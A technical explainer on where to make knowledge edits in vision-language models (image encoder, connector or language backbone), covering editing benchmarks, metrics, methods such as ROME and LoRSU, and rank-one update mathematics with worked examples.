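# Choosing where to edit in vision-language models: image encoder, connector or language backbone

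## The parts of a vision-language model and what an edit changes

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. People use these models to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about pictures. Most have three parts. An image encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), a connector converts those vectors into a form that a language model can take as input, and that language model, called the language backbone, generates the output from the converted vectors and the input text.

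Sometimes the model's answer is wrong or out of date. Retraining the model to fix one answer is expensive, so researchers have developed model editing, which makes a small change to a trained model so that it gives a new answer on one input and, ideally, keeps its other answers the same. In a vision-language model, the change can go into any of the three parts. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2023) built MMEdit, the first benchmark for such edits, in *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?* They pointed out that the error can also start in more than one place, because the model may misread the picture, or read it correctly and then give a false answer.

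### From photograph to answer

LLaVA-1.5 is an open model from 2023 that many editing experiments use. It processes a photo of the Space Needle, an observation tower in Seattle, and the question "Which city is this building in?" in three steps.

Its image encoder is a vision transformer from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. The encoder cuts a 336 by 336 pixel photo into patches 14 pixels wide and passes them through 24 layers. It outputs 576 feature vectors, one per patch, each with 1,024 numbers, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024).

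The connector then changes the width of each vector to match the vectors that the language backbone uses for words. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, wrote this step for the original LLaVA as

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \qquad Z_v = g(X_v),$$

where $X_v$ is the image, $g$ the image encoder and $W$ a matrix learned in training. The columns of $H_v$ are the visual tokens: vectors that take the place of words in the language model's input.

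In the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, the language backbone is Vicuna, a 32-layer model. It receives the 576 visual tokens and the tokens of the question (words or pieces of words) as one sequence, and computes a probability for every possible next token. If the model answers correctly, the most probable continuation is "Seattle".

Liu and colleagues first trained LLaVA's $W$ on about 595,000 image-caption pairs while keeping the image encoder and language model frozen, with their weights unchanged. They then trained $W$ and the language model together. The image encoder stayed frozen in this stage too, so it never adapted to the language model.

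Encoder and backbone are both transformers, that is, stacks of layers of the same design. At each token position the network carries a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. The value of this vector at a given layer and position is a hidden state. An attention block brings in information from other positions, as a weighted mix. In the language backbone it draws only on the current position and earlier ones. An MLP block (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately, with two matrices and a nonlinear function $\sigma$ between them. Leaving out normalisation, one layer $l$ computes

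$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l, \qquad m_l = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma\big(W_{\text{in}}(h_l + a_l)\big),$$

where $h_l$ is the hidden state and $a_l$ the output of attention.

### Other connectors, and models without one

The original LLaVA used the single matrix above as its connector, which is about the simplest possible. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the matrix with a two-layer MLP for LLaVA-1.5, which improved the model's scores. Both versions produce one visual token for each patch.

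*BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) compresses the image much more. It places a transformer of 188 million parameters, the Q-Former, between a frozen image encoder and a frozen language model. The Q-Former has 32 query vectors, which are learned in training and are the same for every image. These queries collect information from the encoder's output through attention, and a linear layer then converts the 32 results to the width of the language model's word vectors. The image of the Space Needle therefore reaches the backbone as 32 visual tokens, compared with 576 in LLaVA-1.5. Li and colleagues intended this bottleneck to pass on the visual information most relevant to text and drop the rest.

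Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) built *MiniGPT-4* from BLIP-2's image encoder and trained Q-Former. They froze both and trained one new linear layer to connect the Q-Former to Vicuna. The connector therefore consists of the Q-Former and the linear layer, and an edit can go into either.

Another family of models keeps visual tokens out of the text sequence. *Flamingo* (2022) inserts new cross-attention layers between the frozen layers of the language model, and text positions attend to the image features through them. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) reports that one such block usually follows every four layers, which adds new parameters equal to about a quarter of the language model's size. Llama 3-V has the same design. *NVLM* (2024) points out that freezing the language model prevents its text-only performance from getting worse. An editor of such a model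 has an extra set of weights to consider, but no visual-token positions to change inside the backbone.

Some models learn from images and text from the start. An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, sort designs by how deeply they integrate the two. They class LLaVA as late fusion, in which a shallow connector joins a pre-trained encoder to a language model. Mid-fusion models such as Qwen3-VL and Kimi K2.5 keep an encoder but feed its output into a joint multimodal backbone. Early-fusion models have no separate encoder. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, trained early-fusion models from scratch, using a single layer to turn image patches into vectors and one transformer for all later processing. These models have no image encoder to edit and only a minimal connector. An and colleagues found that encoder-based designs were still dominant for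 image comprehension in May 2026, so the choice between the three sites still applies to most models that answer questions about pictures.

### Bindings and facts

To answer the question about the Space Needle, a model needs two pieces of knowledge, the link between the photo and the Space Needle and the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. In *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2026) write the link as a pair $(i, e)$ of image and entity, and the fact as a triple $(e_1, r, e_2)$ of entity, relation and entity. The pair is an image-entity binding, and the triple is an entity fact.

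Suppose the model answers "Toronto". It may have taken the tower for the CN Tower, which does stand in Toronto, in which case the binding is wrong and the facts are fine. Or it may have recognised the Space Needle and placed it in the wrong city. The two errors look identical from outside, but two further questions can usually tell them apart: "What is this building?" with the photo, and "Which city is the Space Needle in?" without it. (A model might also get both of these right and still fail to combine them.)

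Correcting the binding should change the answers to many kinds of questions about this photo, such as those about the building's name, height and architect, but no answers to text-only questions. Correcting the fact should change the answer about the city for every photo of the tower and for the text-only question.

Wu and colleagues suspect that the two kinds of knowledge are also located in different places. According to the earlier research they draw on, attention in the early layers of the backbone gathers scattered visual tokens into an entity representation, a vector from which one can identify the pictured thing. MLP blocks in the middle layers then add facts about that entity.

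The existing benchmarks do not test both kinds equally. *VLKEB* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is built around bindings. Each case takes an image of one entity and asks the edited model to give a deliberately false name, for example "Fort Smith" for a picture of Wichita Falls. MMEdit collects ordinary visual questions and captions on which BLIP-2 did badly, and many of these involve no named entity. In one case, the model called a barrier a ladder.

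### Measuring an edit

Let $f(i, x; \theta)$ be the answer that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to image $i$ and question $x$. Given an image $i_e$, a question $x_e$ and a desired answer $y^*$, an edit is meant to produce new weights $\theta'$ such that $f(i_e, x_e; \theta') = y^*$. Researchers then score the edited model on several measures. Below, $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over test cases.

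- Reliability, or efficacy, is the success rate on the edited input: $\mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{1}[f(i_e, x_e; \theta') = y^*]$.
- Generality is the success rate on equivalent inputs. Text generality uses a rephrased question $x_r$, $\mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{1}[f(i_e, x_r; \theta') = y^*]$, and image generality another image $i_r$ of the same thing, $\mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{1}[f(i_r, x_e; \theta') = y^*]$.
- Text locality is the share of unrelated text-only questions $x_l$ whose answers stay the same: $\mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{1}[f(x_l; \theta') = f(x_l; \theta)]$.
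- Image locality is the same for unrelated questions about other images $i_l$: $\mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{1}[f(i_l, x_l; \theta') = f(i_l, x_l; \theta)]$.

Both locality measures compare the edited model's answers with the unedited model's, regardless of whether they are true. An unchanged wrong answer therefore counts as a success, and an unedited model scores 100% by definition. For generality, Cheng and colleagues compare the answer with the edited model's output on the original input instead of with $y^*$, which is equivalent when the edit has worked.

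Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare because the test items differ in difficulty. To test image generality, MMEdit uses pictures generated from captions with Stable Diffusion, while VLKEB uses real photographs of the same entity from another view. To test image locality, MMEdit uses general visual questions, while VLKEB uses images and questions that resemble the edited ones, so an edit is much more likely to affect the answers. VLKEB also measures portability, the success rate on questions that require the new answer as an intermediate step. For example, after an edit that makes the model identify Messi in a picture as Ronaldo, the model should answer "Saudi Arabia" when asked which country this player plays in.

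The scoring rule matters as much as the test items. Exact match gives credit only if the whole answer is right. Token-level scoring gives credit for the share of correct tokens, and Wu and colleagues compute it as

$$\text{acc} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_t = y^*_t\big],$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens in the wanted answer and $\hat{y}_t$ is the model's most probable token at place $t$, given the correct tokens before that place. Imagine an edit that should make the model call the Space Needle photo "Tokyo Tower", and suppose each word is one token. The edit fails and the model still says "Space Needle". Exact match gives 0. Under token-level scoring the model gets "Tokyo" wrong, but the scorer then supplies "Tokyo" and asks for the next token, which almost any language model will guess. The failed edit scores 50%.

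The choice of metric can change which site looks better. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned MiniGPT-4 on visual questions, edits to the connector reached 36.3% reliability by exact match, while edits to the last layer of the backbone reached 0.1%. By token accuracy, the same edits scored 72.5% and 70.1%. Token-level scores also start well above zero. In Wu and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-1.5 had a reliability of 32.4% before any edit.

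### The editing methods

Fine-tuning is the simplest method. It applies a few steps of ordinary gradient descent on the new example and updates only one chosen module. Huang and colleagues used 10 to 20 steps to fine-tune the last layer of the backbone.

MEND and KE (Knowledge Editor) both use a second network, trained in advance on thousands of sample edits. MEND's network takes a low-rank form of the fine-tuning gradient and transforms it into a more targeted weight change. KE's network, a bidirectional LSTM, encodes the question with its old and new answers, then predicts a weight change from these and the gradient.

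SERAC keeps the original weights unchanged and stores edits in an external memory. A classifier checks whether a new question falls within the scope of a stored edit, and if it does, a separate "counterfactual" model answers with that edit in its input. IKE (in-context knowledge editing) changes only the prompt. It puts the new fact before the question, together with worked examples retrieved from a training set.

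Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME in 2022 for text-only models. It treats the output matrix $W$ of one MLP block as a lookup table that maps a vector $k$ representing an entity to a vector $v$ carrying facts about that entity. Once ROME has a vector $v^*$ that produces the new answer, it computes a rank-one change to $W$ in closed form, so that the edited matrix $W'$ satisfies $W'k = v^*$ and other entries change as little as possible.

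Fine-tuning and MEND can each be applied to different parts of the model. Huang and colleagues applied MEND to the last three layers of the backbone, and Wu and colleagues later applied it to earlier layers and to the connector. SERAC and IKE have no comparable site inside the original model, so testing them cannot show where an edit should go.

### Three meanings of "the vision side"

Papers report results for editing "the vision module" or "the visual side", but these terms can refer to different parts of the model. Huang and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned five models from 2023 under the label "FT (Vis)", which covers two different sites.

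| Model | Image encoder | Language backbone | What "FT (Vis)" changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 OPT | ViT-g | OPT-2.7B | connector (Q-Former) |
| MiniGPT-4 | ViT-g | Vicuna-7B | connector (Q-Former) |
| LLaVA-1.5 | ViT-L | Vicuna-7B | connector (MLP) |
| Qwen-VL | ViT-G | Qwen-7B | image encoder, layer 47 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | ViT-L | LLaMA-2-7B | image encoder, layer 23 |

Averaging the "FT (Vis)" results would mix three connector edits with two encoder edits. Wu and colleagues use their label "FT-Vis" in the same way. In their comparison of components, Cheng and colleagues edited BLIP-2's Q-Former and MiniGPT-4's linear layer, which both belong to the connector, though they write about the vision module throughout. Their finding that the vision module is harder to edit than the language model is therefore about connectors.

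A third use of "vision-side edit" refers to changes to the visual tokens after they have entered the language backbone. These changes may alter the hidden states at image positions some layers into the language model while leaving the encoder and connector unchanged. Because the backbone's own layers have already processed the image by that stage, it is safer to reserve "vision-side edit" for changes to the weights of the encoder or connector and to name changes to visual tokens separately.

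## How an edit at each site reaches the answer

An editor can predict some effects of an edit from the design of the model, before running any experiment. Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, write a LLaVA-style model as a chain of functions. In simplified notation,

$$\text{answer} = g\big(p(f(\text{image})),\ h(\text{text})\big),$$

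where $f$ is the image encoder, $p$ the connector, $h$ the table that gives each text token its vector, and $g$ the language backbone. (In the earlier formulas, $f$ was the whole model and $g$ the encoder.)

The same formula applies to much larger models. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected an encoder of about 400 million parameters to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters, and trained only the 50-million-parameter connector between them.

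An edit to the weights in $f$, $p$ or $g$ can affect another input only if that input passes through the changed weights. The size of the effect depends on how much that input resembles the edited input at that point.

### Text-only questions

When a question comes without an image, the model computes $g(h(\text{text}))$ and does not run the encoder or the connector. An edit to either therefore cannot change a text-only answer, so text locality is always 100%. Cheng and colleagues measured 100.0% in all four of their tests of connector fine-tuning. A connector filled with random numbers would get the same score, so this result is not evidence that the editing method works well.

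The guarantee holds only if the input contains no image. If the software attaches a blank image to text questions, the edited weights process that image and the answers can change.

It also limits what a vision-side edit can do. Suppose a model places the Space Needle in Portland, with or without a photo. Editing the connector might make the model answer "Seattle" when shown the photo, but it would still answer "Portland" to the text-only question "Which city is the Space Needle in?" Correcting an entity fact for both kinds of question requires changing the backbone. Text-only questions also pass through $g$, so text locality is no longer guaranteed. The edit may still score well on it, but an editor has to test that.

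### Other questions about the same image

In the formula, $f$ and $p$ take only the image as input, so the visual tokens are the same for every question about it. In *Question Aware Vision Transformer for Multimodal Reasoning*, Ganz, Kittenplon and colleagues (2024) write the standard encoder as $\mathcal{V}(I)$, a function of the image $I$ alone, and contrast it with an encoder $\mathcal{V}(I|Q)$ that also depends on the question $Q$.

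Suppose an editor adjusts the connector until the model answers "Seattle" instead of "Toronto" for a photo of the Space Needle. The backbone will receive the same altered visual tokens when a user asks for the building's name, its height or the weather in the picture. This is useful if the model had bound the photo to the wrong building, but if only the fact about the city was wrong, the edit could make correct answers to those other questions wrong.

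The answers need not all change, because the backbone combines the visual tokens with each question differently. For a small edit,

$$\Delta s_q \approx J_q\,\Delta H,$$

where $\Delta H$ is the change in the visual tokens, $s_q$ the scores of the possible next tokens for question $q$, and $J_q$ the derivative of those scores with respect to the visual tokens. The edit fixes $\Delta H$ for all questions, but $J_q$ varies. For some questions it is probably close to zero. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult questions about images, Lee and colleagues found that GLM-5.2 scored 56.8% with the images and still 42.3% without them, when guessing would give about 12%. Where the model can answer from the text alone, a vision-side edit has little influence. Cheng and colleagues suggest a related reason why their connector edits worked less well than backbone edits: changing the last layer of the backbone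 acts directly on the output, while changing the connector acts only on the backbone's input.

Visual tokens usually stay independent of the question inside the backbone as well. According to *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), LLaVA's input is a system prompt, then the visual tokens, then the user's prompt. Positions in the backbone cannot attend to later ones, so the question cannot affect the hidden states at image positions in any layer. Information from the image and the question combines only at the text positions after the image.

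Hidden states at image positions can depend on the question if the question comes before the image, although the visual tokens that enter the backbone still cannot. In LLaVA's training data, Liu and colleagues randomly put the first question before or after the image. Image positions can also depend on a question that comes after the image if the model relaxes the causal mask, which stops each position from attending to later ones. *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (Pei, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by letting image positions attend to later text. The change raised the score on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in pictures, from 32.0 to 38.5, but raised the score on the similar OCR-VQA only from 22.5 to 23.0.

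### Other images

All images pass through the same encoder and connector, so editing either one for a single image can change the visual tokens of every other image. A rank-one edit of a linear connector shows how this happens.

For simplicity, let each image have a single feature vector. Let $k$ be the vector that the encoder produces for the edited image, $W$ the connector's matrix, and $v$ a visual token that leads to the wanted answer. (A real editor would have to search for $v$, for example by gradient descent.) The connector now produces $Wk$. The edit must add a matrix $\Delta W$ such that $(W + \Delta W)k = v$, which means

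$$\Delta W\,k = v - Wk.$$

Many matrices satisfy this equation, and the natural choice is the smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries. The equation fixes the dot product of each row of $\Delta W$ with $k$. The shortest vector with a given dot product with $k$ points along $k$, so every row is a multiple of $k$. The result is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}.$$

For any other feature vector $x$, the output changes by

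$$\Delta W\,x = (v - Wk)\,\frac{k^\top x}{k^\top k}.$$

The edit therefore moves every image that isn't orthogonal to $k$ along the same line, by an amount proportional to the image's overlap with $k$.

As an example, take $W$ as the 2×2 identity matrix, $k = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0, 1)$. Then

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W + \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

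| Image | Feature vector | Overlap with $k$ | Visual token before | Visual token after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Similar | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) |
| Orthogonal | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The edited image now has the same visual token as the orthogonal one, so the backbone cannot distinguish them. This is the desired result if the edited image is a photo of the Space Needle that the model misidentified as the CN Tower, and the orthogonal image is a photo it already identified as the Space Needle. The shift in the similar image may improve generality if that image is another misidentified photo of the Space Needle, but it may cause a new error if the image shows the CN Tower. The formula treats both cases alike because it uses only the overlap.

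This toy example uses far fewer dimensions than LLaVA, whose feature vectors have 1,024 numbers. Many more of LLaVA's image vectors can therefore be orthogonal to each other, though those of similar-looking images will still overlap. LLaVA-1.5's connector is also a two-layer MLP, so the formula applies to only one of its matrices at a time.

The bigger difference is that a real image has many feature vectors. An MLP connector maps each patch independently, as Lee and colleagues state for their own model. The vector $k$ therefore represents one patch, and a change aimed at a patch of sky above the Space Needle also affects similar patches of sky in other photos. To set all 576 visual tokens of a LLaVA-1.5 image at once, an editor has to satisfy 576 equations. If the 576 feature vectors are linearly independent, they span 576 of the 1,024 dimensions, and the smallest edit is guaranteed to leave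 a patch unchanged only if its feature vector is orthogonal to all of them.

An editor can choose which inputs to protect. ROME, the rank-one method for text-only models, includes such a correction. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, use

$$\Delta W = \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}, \qquad C = KK^\top,$$

where the columns of $K$ are inputs that the layer receives on a sample of ordinary text. If $C$ is the identity matrix, this is the formula above. Otherwise the edit avoids directions that are common in the sample. In the toy example, if the sample consists almost entirely of vectors like $(0.8, 0.6)$, the similar image stays nearly in place. But the orthogonal image now moves from $(0, 1)$ to about $(1.33, -0.33)$. Two dimensions leave room to protect only one direction. A real connector has room for many more, but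 the editor still needs a sample that represents the images that matter. Meng and colleagues took theirs from Wikipedia text, and a connector would need image features instead.

When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned connectors, image locality fell below 10%, so the risk to other images is real. But changing a connector does not have to damage what the model can do with other images. Lee and colleagues further trained GLM-5.2's connector on single visual tasks, using 1,000 examples for each, and tested it on BLINK, a benchmark of 14 visual tasks. Across nine such runs, accuracy on the 13 tasks outside the training changed by between −0.2 and +7.4 points. Stable accuracy is a weaker test than locality, because individual answers can change while accuracy stays level. A thousand varied examples also constrain the connector much more than a single edit does.

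### The same update inside the backbone

ROME edits the output matrix of an MLP block in the language model. There, the key $k$ is the vector that enters this matrix at one token position. At a text position after the image, attention has already brought in information from the visual tokens and the earlier words, so $k$ can depend on both the image and the question. Two questions about the same photo then give different keys, and an edit made for one can have less effect on the other. A connector edit has the same key for both questions, so it changes the connector's output in the same way for both.

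How much this helps depends on how the key combines image and question. If the key places an image vector and a question vector side by side, each of length 1, its overlap with another key is the average of the image overlap and the question overlap. For the same photo with an unrelated question, the overlap is $(1 + 0)/2 = 0.5$, so half of the change still applies. For the similar image from the table with the same question, it is $(0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.9$, which is worse than the 0.8 in the connector.

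If each entry of the key is instead active only for a particular combination of image and question, the overlap is the product of the image overlap and the question overlap. This gives 0 for the unrelated question and 0.8 for the similar image. The nonlinear function in the MLP block can create such entries. Real keys probably lie between the two cases, so the architecture allows selectivity but doesn't guarantee it.

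How much of the question the key carries also depends on the token position. ROME takes its key from the last token of the subject's name and averages it over 50 short random texts placed before the name. Meng and colleagues did this so that the key would represent the subject in any context, which makes it a poor example of a key that carries the question. MultEdit, the backbone editing method that Basu and colleagues propose, uses the last token of the phrase that refers to the pictured entity, such as "this building", and does not average. The word "city" can influence this key in "Which city is this building in?", where it comes before that token, but not in "This building is in which city?", where it comes after. At image positions the key usually carries nothing of the question, so an edit there separates questions no better than an edit to the connector.

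### Models that the formula does not fit

In some models the connector takes the question as input. Dai, Li and colleagues (2023), in *InstructBLIP*, feed the instruction to the Q-Former as well as to the backbone. Its tokens interact with the query vectors through attention, which changes what the queries collect from the image:

$$\text{answer} = g\big(p(f(\text{image}), \text{text}),\ h(\text{text})\big).$$

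An edit to this Q-Former can be specific to a question, though an edit to the encoder still cannot. The edit doesn't affect text-only answers as long as the model runs the Q-Former only when there is an image. In one version of the model, removing the Q-Former's text input lowered accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of science questions with images, from 70.4% to 63.4%. BLIP-2's Q-Former normally takes no text, but Li and colleagues gave it the question when they fine-tuned the model for visual question answering, so an editor has to check which version of BLIP-2 is in use.

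A few designs feed the question into the image encoder. Ganz and colleagues' encoder adds vectors for the question to the attention in its upper layers. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *iGVLM*, use two branches, one that ignores the question and one in which the question rescales and shifts the features at every layer. They describe both designs as exceptions, since most vision-language models still encode the image without the question.

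Cross-attention models have a different kind of edit site, the layers added between those of the language model. If the model skips these layers when there is no image, editing them cannot change text-only answers. The layers compute their attention queries from text positions, whose hidden states can carry the question, so an edit there could in principle change the answers to some questions about an image and not others. Neither LLaVA's connector nor its backbone allows both. Whether the added layers are skipped needs checking for each model. The blocks that *Flamingo* adds, for example, contain feed-forward layers as well as cross-attention, and the feed-forward layers could run on text alone.

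The image encoder described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) passes on features from its 4th, 8th, 16th, 24th and 31st layers together with its final output. An edit to layer 20 therefore changes the features from layers 24 and 31 and the final output, but not the features from layers 4, 8 and 16. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes that many models combine visual tokens at the input with cross-attention in some layers. In those models, an edit to the encoder can affect the answer through both the visual tokens and the cross-attention.

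In early-fusion models, images and text share all weights except the small layer that turns patches into vectors, so only an edit to that layer is certain to leave text-only answers unchanged. Some models trained on images and text together, such as Qwen3-VL, still keep a separate image encoder. Text-only questions bypass that encoder, so editing it also leaves their answers unchanged.

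## Editing the image encoder

Editing the image encoder changes the features that every later part of the model uses. Editing benchmarks have seldom tested such edits, although they seem the natural way to fix a model that misreads images. Most published results under labels such as "vision" or "visual" come from edits to the connector.

### Which "vision" edits changed the encoder

The table below shows which part of each model researchers fine-tuned under such labels in three papers. One of them, *Lifelong Knowledge Editing for Vision Language Models with Low-Rank Mixture-of-Experts*, introduces the editing method LiveEdit and compares it with a baseline called FT-M. The paper's supplement describes FT-M as fine-tuning the visual encoder, but the settings listed there give the connector as the fine-tuned part for all three models.

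| Source | Label | Connector tuned | Encoder tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | vision block or module | BLIP-2 OPT, MiniGPT-4 | none |
| Huang and colleagues | FT (Vis) | BLIP-2 OPT, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen-VL (layer 47), mPLUG-Owl2 (layer 23) |
| *Lifelong Knowledge Editing* | FT-M | BLIP-2 OPT, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 | none |

Of these ten combinations of paper and model, eight tuned the connector and only two the encoder.

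The labels have misled other researchers. *Efficient Few-Shot Continual Learning in Vision-Language Models* (Panos, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) cites Cheng and colleagues as having found severe forgetting after updates to vision encoders, but the updates were to connectors.

*Visual-Oriented Fine-Grained Knowledge Editing for MultiModal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a baseline called "FT-Visual" reaches 85.7% reliability and 100% locality on LLaVA-NeXT, compared with 84.0% and 82.9% for fine-tuning the language model. Readers can't tell from such scores whether the encoder or the connector was tuned, because perfect text locality follows from the architecture in both cases. They have to check the settings or the code.

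### Fine-tuning one encoder layer

In both of their encoder tests, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder's last layer to attach a false name to one image. They took 25 gradient steps for Qwen-VL and 30 for mPLUG-Owl2. The table compares the results with those from fine-tuning the last layer of the same model's backbone.

| Score (%) | Qwen-VL encoder | Qwen-VL backbone | mPLUG-Owl2 encoder | mPLUG-Owl2 backbone |
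|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 100.0 | 97.9 | 97.2 | 99.2 |
| Text generality | 95.3 | 96.3 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| Image generality | 62.3 | 95.5 | 82.4 | 99.4 |
| Text locality | 100.0 | 72.8 | 100.0 | 71.4 |
| Image locality | 14.1 | 37.2 | 50.1 | 34.3 |
| Portability | 30.6 | 16.2 | 74.1 | 42.8 |

The encoder edits worked on the edited image but often failed on another photo of the same entity. The backbone edits succeeded on those photos, so the photos were not too difficult. The encoder edit probably attached the new name to details of one picture instead of to what the pictures have in common. But Huang and colleagues used a learning rate 20 times higher for the encoder than for the backbone, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the edit was made.

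The other image scores differ between the two models. In mPLUG-Owl2, the encoder edit raised portability from 44.3% before editing to 74.1%, the best result of any method on that model. In Qwen-VL, it lowered portability from 34.3% to 30.6%. Image locality was better than with the backbone edit in one model and worse in the other. Two models with one edited layer each are too few to explain the difference.

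Encoder edits also quickly became less reliable when Huang and colleagues made further edits. After ten more, reliability on the earlier ones had dropped from 100% to 39.0% in Qwen-VL and 40.4% in mPLUG-Owl2, compared with 61.5% and 44.6% for backbone edits. Unedited models can score around a third under token-level scoring, so the earlier encoder edits may have had little remaining effect.

### Choosing which weights to change

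Fine-tuning a whole layer changes millions of weights that the encoder also uses for other images. An editor can try to limit the damage by changing fewer of them.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, developed a method for choosing where to edit image classifiers. We can learn little about vision-language models from their scores, but the procedure could transfer. They first searched for the best layers to edit, using 100 pictures of volleyball that a 12-layer classifier had misclassified as basketball. They fine-tuned either the attention blocks or the MLP blocks in every run of three consecutive layers. Editing the MLP blocks of layers 8 to 10 gave the best balance between generality and locality. Editing attention blocks did more harm to predictions on unrelated images.

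Within those layers, a second network picks the weights. It takes the image's features as input and produces a mask $m$ of zeros and ones, which restricts the edit:

$$\phi' = \phi + m \odot \Delta\phi,$$

where $\phi$ are the encoder's weights, $\Delta\phi$ is the update from fine-tuning and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Weights with a zero in the mask stay as they were.

Training the mask network would normally require many examples of real errors. Yang and colleagues made artificial ones by pasting a small patch from one photo into another, which shifts the classifier's prediction. They then fine-tuned the masked weights to move the prediction for the altered photo back towards the prediction for the original, and trained the mask network to make this work with few weights. For a real error, the editor runs the trained mask network once and fine-tunes the weights it selects. The sparsest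 masks changed 0.83% of the classifier's weights. Random masks did much worse than learned ones when less than 1.65% of the weights were changed, so the choice of weights matters most for very small edits.

Panos and colleagues worked on the encoder of a vision-language model, LLaVA-1.5. Their method, LoRSU, needs no second network. It chooses weights by their gradients in three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the new images for the encoder's weights.
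2. In each layer, score every attention head by the sum of the squared gradients of its query, key and value matrices. Update the two highest-scoring heads out of 16, using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix.
3. In the first matrix of each MLP block, update only the 10% of entries with the largest squared gradients.

All other weights stay frozen. The reason for using squared gradients is that a gradient step of size $\eta$ changes weight $j$ by $-\eta g_j$, where $g_j$ is its gradient. If $S$ is the set of weights that the step may change, the loss therefore changes by approximately

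$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx -\eta \sum_{j \in S} g_j^2.$$

For a set $S$ of a given size, the loss falls fastest if $S$ contains the weights with the largest squared gradients. This calculation uses only the new images, so it doesn't measure whether the same weights matter for other images. The only protection for other images is that most weights don't change.

The attention heads matter less than the MLP entries. When Panos and colleagues trained on German traffic signs, LoRSU raised accuracy by 9.7 points. Accuracy rose by 7.7 points with an earlier method that changes only selected MLP entries, and by 7.8 points with a version of LoRSU that used two randomly chosen heads.

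The encoder can be edited with either of two losses. CLIP's own loss trains the encoder to match an image to a caption such as "The person in this image is washing dishes". It doesn't involve the backbone and needed 25 times less computation than the answer loss. The answer loss compares the whole model's answer with the correct one, and its gradient passes back through the frozen backbone to the encoder.

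### Updating the encoder or the backbone

Panos and colleagues also ran the most direct comparison of the two sites. They trained LLaVA-1.5 on eight datasets, one at a time. Training on each dataset took five rounds, which covered different classes, with up to 50 images per class. This is closer to adapting a model to a new kind of image than to editing a single fact, and they measured accuracy instead of reliability and locality. The table shows the change in accuracy on the trained dataset, in percentage points, with the average change on the other datasets in brackets. The first three results columns use the answer loss.

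| Dataset | Backbone, LoRA | Encoder, LoRA | Encoder, LoRSU | Encoder, LoRSU with CLIP loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | −0.7 (−0.3) | −1.4 (−6.7) | +6.9 (−0.4) | +9.7 (−1.3) |
| Activities at home | +9.9 (0.0) | −1.6 (−16.5) | +22.0 (−1.1) | +19.1 (−0.4) |
| Animals in odd settings | −1.8 (−0.7) | −1.8 (−9.8) | +1.0 (−3.4) | +1.3 (−0.5) |
| Aircraft types | +4.6 (+0.4) | +6.2 (−3.1) | +8.9 (−0.4) | +8.2 (−0.7) |
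| Satellite images | +1.0 (+0.2) | +1.7 (+0.2) | −0.7 (−0.5) | +7.0 (+0.2) |
| Spatial relations | +21.9 (+1.0) | +20.2 (−5.3) | +23.4 (−3.6) | +2.3 (−0.3) |
| Hateful memes | +10.2 (−2.1) | +12.5 (−1.5) | +12.2 (+0.2) | +0.3 (+0.2) |
| Scientific figures | −2.4 (+0.6) | −2.0 (+0.7) | +0.3 (+0.1) | +0.3 (−0.1) |

Panos and colleagues conclude that updating the encoder works better than updating the backbone for unfamiliar kinds of images. LoRSU with the CLIP loss beats the backbone update on all five recognition datasets (the first five rows), but those columns differ in method as well as site. With plain LoRA and the same loss at both sites, the encoder's advantage disappears. The average gain is 4.2 points for the encoder and 5.3 for the backbone, and scores on the other datasets fall by 5.3 points after encoder updates but only 0.1 after backbone updates. Much of LoRSU's success therefore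 comes from how it selects weights. Panos and colleagues did not try the same selection in the backbone, so we can't tell from these results which site would do better if both used it.

The choice of loss matters most for spatial relations, where the model judges whether a caption such as "the cat is under the table" is true. LLaVA-1.5 started at 51.5% accuracy on this task, barely above guessing. Updating its encoder added 2.3 points with the CLIP loss and 23.4 with the answer loss. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether training through the frozen backbone improved the encoder's features for spatial relations or produced features that push the backbone towards the right answer in some other way.

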